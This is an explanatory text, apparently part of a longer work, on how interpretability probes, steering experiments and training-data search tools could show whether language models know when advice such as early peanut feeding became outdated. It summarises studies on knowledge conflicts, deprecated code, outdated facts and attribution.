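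Suppose a model recommends an early start however the tester words the question, and keeps the honey rule, but gives today's advice when asked about 2012. It recommends avoiding peanut in Velland whether or not the snack contained any, and it recommends an early start with both flours. This model knows the current advice and doesn't depend on particular words. But it has not shown that it knows when the advice changed, and it applies a general rule about early feeding even to a poison.

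Another model might also get 2012 wrong, but reject the flavouring trial, treat the two flours differently and explain both decisions. A tester who asked only about dates would rank the two models equally, although the second model's answers are much better evidence that it can apply the reasons for the advice to a new case.

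## Evidence from inside the model and from its training data

Most testers can see only a chatbot's answers. When developers release a model's parameters, researchers can also examine the numbers it computes while answering. When developers release the training text too, researchers can search it for earlier versions of an answer. Both kinds of evidence could help distinguish a model that repeats a verdict on peanut from one that connects the verdict with the LEAP trial.

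### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and after each layer it holds a list of numbers, its activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from these numbers. Suppose they want to know whether a model's activations distinguish outdated practices from current ones. They could write several hundred prompts, half about each kind, and record the activations at the last token. They would then fit a weight for each number using some of the prompts and test the result on the others:

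probability that the practice is outdated = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*)

The *h* values are the activations, the *w* values are the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is the same function as in preference tuning. Researchers often report a probe's success as its AUROC, which here is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen outdated practice higher than a randomly chosen current one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

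A probe has so many weights that it might memorise which words appear in which half of the prompts. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on a control task, in which each word has a random label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, gives the resulting measure:

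selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scored 90% on the real task and 85% on random labels would have a selectivity of only five points, so memorisation could explain most of its success. Other useful checks are testing the probe on practices absent from its training prompts and comparing it with a classifier given only the words of the prompt.

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues removed the direction a probe had found and measured the effect on the model's performance. Researchers can also add a direction (steering) or copy activations from one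 prompt into another, as van Adrichem and colleagues did to change the tense of a verb.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) shows that information can be present in a model's activations without the model using it much. The researchers took a probe that detects whether a statement is true, and split one model's activations into many separate features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

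*Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading and steering a signal together is a stronger test than doing either alone. But steering can change a model's answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Removing the signal and checking whether the answer changes is therefore a better test of whether the model relies on it.

### Separating a norm from the words around it

A model component that seems to respond to a norm may be responding to a word. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested this in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* with 227 pairs of short phrases. The phrases in each pair differed by a few words that made one better than the other, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs involved morality, some involved etiquette, prudence, taste or evidence, and some described things without judging anyone. The researchers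 tested each phrase with and without the word "morally" after it.

One study found ten attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) in each of 14 models that strongly affected moral answers. The same heads mattered about as much for answers about rude remarks and risky shortcuts. Removing them reduced the models' distinction between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios on a separate moral test by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. So the models used these heads for evaluation in general, not only for morality. Another set of supposedly moral features responded mostly to the word "morally".

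The activations also contained information about which standard applied. In seven of eight models, removing the direction for moral words weakened the preference for the morally better phrase by 2% to 11%, so this information had only a small effect on the verdict.

A probe for outdated practices would need similar controls, because it might respond to the word "outdated" or to anything a parent shouldn't do. Researchers could present the same practice with and without the word, and include some practices that are wrong but were never recommended. To test whether the model grasps reasons, they could use two prompts that differ only in a trial's result and copy the activations for that result from one to the other. If the model's advice changed to match the copied result, the result must have influenced it.

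### When a prompt contradicts a norm the model knows

A model that gives the wrong norm may never have learned the right one, or may have learned it but followed something in the prompt instead. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases in *The Culture Within*, using 9,261 scenarios they built from descriptions of customs in 75 countries. In one scenario, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the description, people there don't open gifts immediately, but one version of the prompt includes the claim that they do.

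The researchers asked three models for advice in their own words. Two other models judged whether the advice matched the documented norm.

| What the prompt included | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the country nor a norm | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| The country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| The country and the true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| The country and a contradictory norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

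Adding a false norm to a prompt that named the country lowered the share of correct answers by 32 to 47 percentage points. Arif and colleagues then trained a probe to predict, before the model wrote the first word of its answer, whether it would resist the false norm. The probe's AUROC was 0.791 for Llama, 0.841 for Gemma and 0.917 for Qwen. A classifier given only the words of the prompt scored 0.14 to 0.23 lower.

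A model can hardly defend a norm it hasn't learned, so the probe might have detected only whether the model knew the country's norm. To check, the researchers kept only the scenarios that the model had answered correctly when the prompt named the country and stated no norm. A probe that detected only this knowledge should have done little better than guessing on these scenarios, but the scores hardly changed, at 0.779, 0.831 and 0.915. The probe was therefore detecting how the model handled the contradiction. However, a single correct answer is a rough measure of knowledge, and the model may have learned some of these norms more firmly than others.

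Much of the signal came from the false statement itself. The probe still scored between 0.747 and 0.844 when the prompt left out the country and so gave the statement nothing specific to contradict, possibly because some statements are easier to believe than others.

The researchers also prevented Llama and Gemma from drawing on the false norm while they wrote. On scenarios the models had answered correctly from the country alone, this raised correct answers from 25.5% to 88.9% for Llama and from 17.6% to 85.7% for Gemma. On scenarios they had got wrong, it raised correct answers only to 13.9% and 25.8%. Some of this is unsurprising, because a prompt can't erase anything from a model's parameters, and hiding the false norm nearly recreates the prompt without it. Two other results are more informative: hiding the norm in just a few middle layers achieved most of the effect, and the models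 took in true norms at the same depth. The models seem to have no separate step for checking a stated norm against what they have learned.

The models gave the correct advice only 5% to 7.5% of the time when the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, but 43% to 91% of the time when the user expressed doubt about it. A chatbot that finds the British peanut leaflet of 1998 in a search could therefore follow it despite having learned the current advice, especially as the leaflet comes from an official body. The Gemini models may have failed in this way when Bergamaschi and colleagues gave them superseded medical advice.

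Further training on examples with false norms raised correct answers to between 85% and 93%, including for countries that the training had left out. But the models then did 5 to 7 points worse when the stated norm was true. This drop could be larger for norms that change. Like a false norm, a guideline published after a model's cutoff contradicts what the model has learned, so a model trained to resist contradictions might reject it.

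### Conflicts over deprecated code

*That's Deprecated!* looked for a similar conflict in three small Llama 3 models after telling them that a function they had just used was deprecated. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, still used the function in about 83% of its new programs. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on the activations at the first token of the answer. They also trained probes on questions about capital cities and Olympic winners, where the prompt contained a false answer, and tested whether those probes worked on code.

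The table shows the accuracy for some of the largest model's 32 layers, numbered from 0.

| Layer | Capitals and Olympics | Code | Trained on capitals and Olympics, tested on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.4% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 78.4% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 99.4% | 50.0% |
| 15 | 95.9% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 19 | 97.3% | 100% | 63.1% |
| 20 | 97.5% | 100% | 80.7% |
| 21 | 97.7% | 100% | 72.7% |
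| 22 | 98.2% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 31 | 99.4% | 100% | 50.0% |

The probe's near-perfect scores on code may reflect an easy task. The researchers describe the probe as detecting whether an answer relies on the model's own knowledge or on the prompt. But their code data consist of 234 conflicting statements and 234 true ones, so the probe may only have learned to recognise a deprecation notice. They report no comparison with a classifier that sees only the words, which would have settled whether it had.

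The last column is a better test of whether the model represents conflict in general, because the two subjects share little vocabulary. The probe mostly did no better than guessing there. The researchers take the peak around layer 20 as a sign that a general representation emerges in larger models. But that peak is the best result from many layers, and in the 3-billion-parameter model the same kind of probe scored only 28% at one layer. At that layer the probe's signal was mostly reversed between subjects, which shouldn't happen if it reliably tracks conflict.

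Steering had modest effects. The researchers computed the average difference between activations with and without a conflict, kept the part along the probe's direction, and added or subtracted it. On two sets of programming problems, this switched the model between its usual code and code that followed the notice in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. Steering the largest model to follow the notice worked in only about 10% of cases on one set and 6% on the other. A direction learned from examples about capitals and Olympic winners worked in 12.6% of coding cases overall. Although a probe could detect the signal almost perfectly, changing the signal gave little control over the code. Stronger steering or a different layer might have worked better.

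### Telling outdated answers from invented ones

Both studies put the conflicting information in the prompt. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's activations reveal that an answer is out of date when the prompt contains no hint of this. They wrote 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, company chairs and owners, using time-stamped records from Wikidata, a public database. For each of six models, they noted whether the correct answer had changed between that model's training cutoff and April 2026, and sorted the answers into five categories.

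| Category | Changed since the cutoff? | The model's answer | Example from Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Correct | Mark Carney at the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | Someone who had already left before the cutoff | Toshiba as the owner of Dynabook in 2020, instead of Sharp |
| Stale recall | Yes | Someone who had already left before the cutoff | Thomas Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, instead of Luis Enrique |
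| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the time of the cutoff | Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, instead of Josh Shapiro |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody in the recorded history | A coach whom the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva is not recorded as having had |

Similar categories would be useful for norms. Suppose someone today asks a model with a 2012 cutoff for the official British advice on when to give children peanut. The answer "wait until three" would be stale recall, because the government had dropped that advice before the cutoff. The answer "there is no need to delay or to start early" would be obsolete-current, the best answer the model could have learned.

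The researchers trained a probe to predict whether the correct answer had changed since the cutoff. They tested it on facts missing from the probe's training data and only on questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the year in the question could reveal the answer. Its AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across the six models. Existing methods that look for uncertainty, inconsistency or falsehood averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, little better than guessing, largely because models often give outdated answers confidently. A second probe separated stale recall from confabulation with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99, though one model had only 18 cases of stale recall.

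A model can't have read about a change that happened after its last training text, so it is unclear what the first probe detects. The probe seems to use more than how often such posts change hands. Elbadry and colleagues tested a simple formula that estimated only this rate, using changes before the cutoff. On facts that had changed before, the formula scored 0.709 and the probe scored 0.905. The probe also distinguished stale recall from anachronism, although both name a former holder. It may use hints that a change was coming, such as how long someone had already served, or traces of text from after the stated cutoff. The researchers don't establish which.

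The researchers also gave pairs of models with different cutoffs the same questions about facts that had changed between the two cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff received the higher score at least 97.5% of the time, which suggests that the signal depends on the model as well as the question. But the researchers trained a separate probe for each model, using labels that already reflected that model's cutoff, so the probes may account for some of the difference.

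The signal could still be useful. In a simulation where a system could look up only a fifth of its answers, choosing which ones to check by the probe's score caught 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% for the formula and 45% for a measure of uncertainty.

It is unknown whether the models use this signal, because the researchers steered with a different direction from the one the probe reads. They used the average difference between activations for stale and correct answers. Adding it made the outdated name less likely, but removing it changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2 and fewer than 10% from two other models, so those models evidently didn't depend on it.

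### What the method would need to work for norms

A post such as governor has one holder at a time, and the date each holder left is recorded. To use the same method on norms, researchers would need an equally clear record of which norm applied when. Official guidelines come closest, and researchers could start with the pairs of old and new recommendations that Guan and colleagues collected. Common practice has no such record and, as in Melbourne, may differ from official advice.

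They would also need to match each answer to one version of the norm. This is easy when the answer is a name and much harder when it is a paragraph of advice that includes half of a revision, as many answers in ChronoEvo did.

The activations would have to contain some sign that the norm was likely to change. Elections and contracts make changes in office partly predictable, whereas a trial can overturn medical advice at any time. Still, text from 2012 could have mentioned that researchers were testing early peanut feeding, which might have marked the advice as unsettled. There may be fewer clues when a word gradually becomes impolite. Even the probe for office-holders did worse on facts that text rarely mentions with a date. Its AUROC was 0.782 for the least mentioned quarter of facts and 0.945 for the most mentioned quarter.

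A probe trained on office-holders might not transfer to norms. Elbadry and colleagues extended their data to 18 kinds of fact, but the answer was still always a person, an organisation or a title. When they trained the probe on four kinds and tested it on the other 14, its average AUROC was 0.785. They list medical guidelines, legislation and programming tools as future work. Even if the method worked on those subjects, it would detect knowledge that may have expired and would not show whether the model had learned the reasons for a norm.

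### Searching the training text

Researchers can also search a model's training data for the source of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is all public. For the largest of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, usually in under five seconds.

The tool first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. For each stretch, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which favors long ones with rare words. It keeps a number equal to 5% of the answer's tokens, or 23 for an answer of 450 tokens. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by relevance. A sentence about peanut and immune tolerance would probably lead to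 articles on the LEAP trial, but "it is now outdated" might be too common to be kept.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, used this tool on 26,382 answers that OLMo-2-32B gave to moral questions in English. They report that only about 3.1% of the tokens overlapped word for word with the training text the tool returned, and that the figure was practically the same for correct and incorrect answers. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its final decision. They conclude that the model abstracts from many sources and doesn't reproduce memorised judgments.

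The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The tool keeps only a limited number of stretches of text, which may have lowered the measured overlap and could also help explain why correct and incorrect answers had similar results. A final decision may be only a word or two long, which leaves little to match. A model could also repeat a familiar verdict without copying a whole sentence.

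Exact matching also misses sources that differ slightly in wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival tool at placing the true source near the top of its results.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, searched by meaning instead. They converted the training text of the small SmolLM models into lists of numbers that are close together for passages with similar meanings, then looked for the passages closest to each output. Some subjects have more similar text than others, so they compared the result with new human writing:

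calibrated score = similarity of the model's text ÷ typical similarity of new human text

A score of 1 means that the model's text is as close to the training data as a person's would be. SmolLM scored about 1 when it continued an existing document and higher when it wrote without a prompt. This kind of search could connect "hold back the groundnut paste" with old advice about peanut butter. But passages for and against delay mention the same foods and ages, so a researcher would still have to read the matches to see which ones recommend delay.

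### Why precedents don't settle the question

If a chatbot correctly calls the advice to delay peanut outdated, a search of its training text would probably find many pages with the same verdict. Those matches wouldn't prove that the chatbot was repeating the pages, because an allergist, or a model that had worked out the verdict from the trial, would use much the same words. Liu and colleagues warn that the documents their tool finds shouldn't be taken as causes of the answer.

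Influence functions estimate how much a model's answer would change if one document had been missing from training, without retraining the model. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of the method on small models. They removed all the sentences that contained a chosen fact or grammatical pattern, trained a second model on the rest, and confirmed that it hadn't learned the fact or pattern. They then tested whether the method identified the removed sentences as influential on the model trained with them. The sentences it selected were usually relevant but didn't always contain the fact or pattern. For an answer about peanuts, such a method might therefore select a page about egg allergy, and a researcher couldn't tell from the score alone whether the model had used the page's reasoning or only its vocabulary.

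Finding no precedent in the training data doesn't prove that a model understands a norm either. The source may be in another language, in tuning data that the developer hasn't released, or in wording that the search missed. A model can also reach a new verdict without understanding the reasons for it. A model trained on many texts that pair "start early" with "allergenic food" could recommend introducing the invented flour early, even though no document mentions that flour.

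Sindlinger and colleagues describe earlier experiments with different results on how far models generalize beyond direct examples. In one, Misra and Mahowald removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from the training text, and the models still learned the pattern from related phrases. In another, Oba and colleagues introduced made-up words, and the models learned how to use them from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

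Removing text and retraining would test for norms more directly than any search. Researchers could train one model on a full collection and another on the same collection without any statement that delaying peanut is outdated or that babies should start early. Both would keep the LEAP trial's figures. If the second model still recommended an early start, it would probably have drawn on the evidence, provided the filter had also caught reworded advice. As with vintage models, a failure might only mean that the model was too weak, since even Sindlinger and colleagues' largest training set had just 5.6 billion tokens, about a fiftieth of talkie's.
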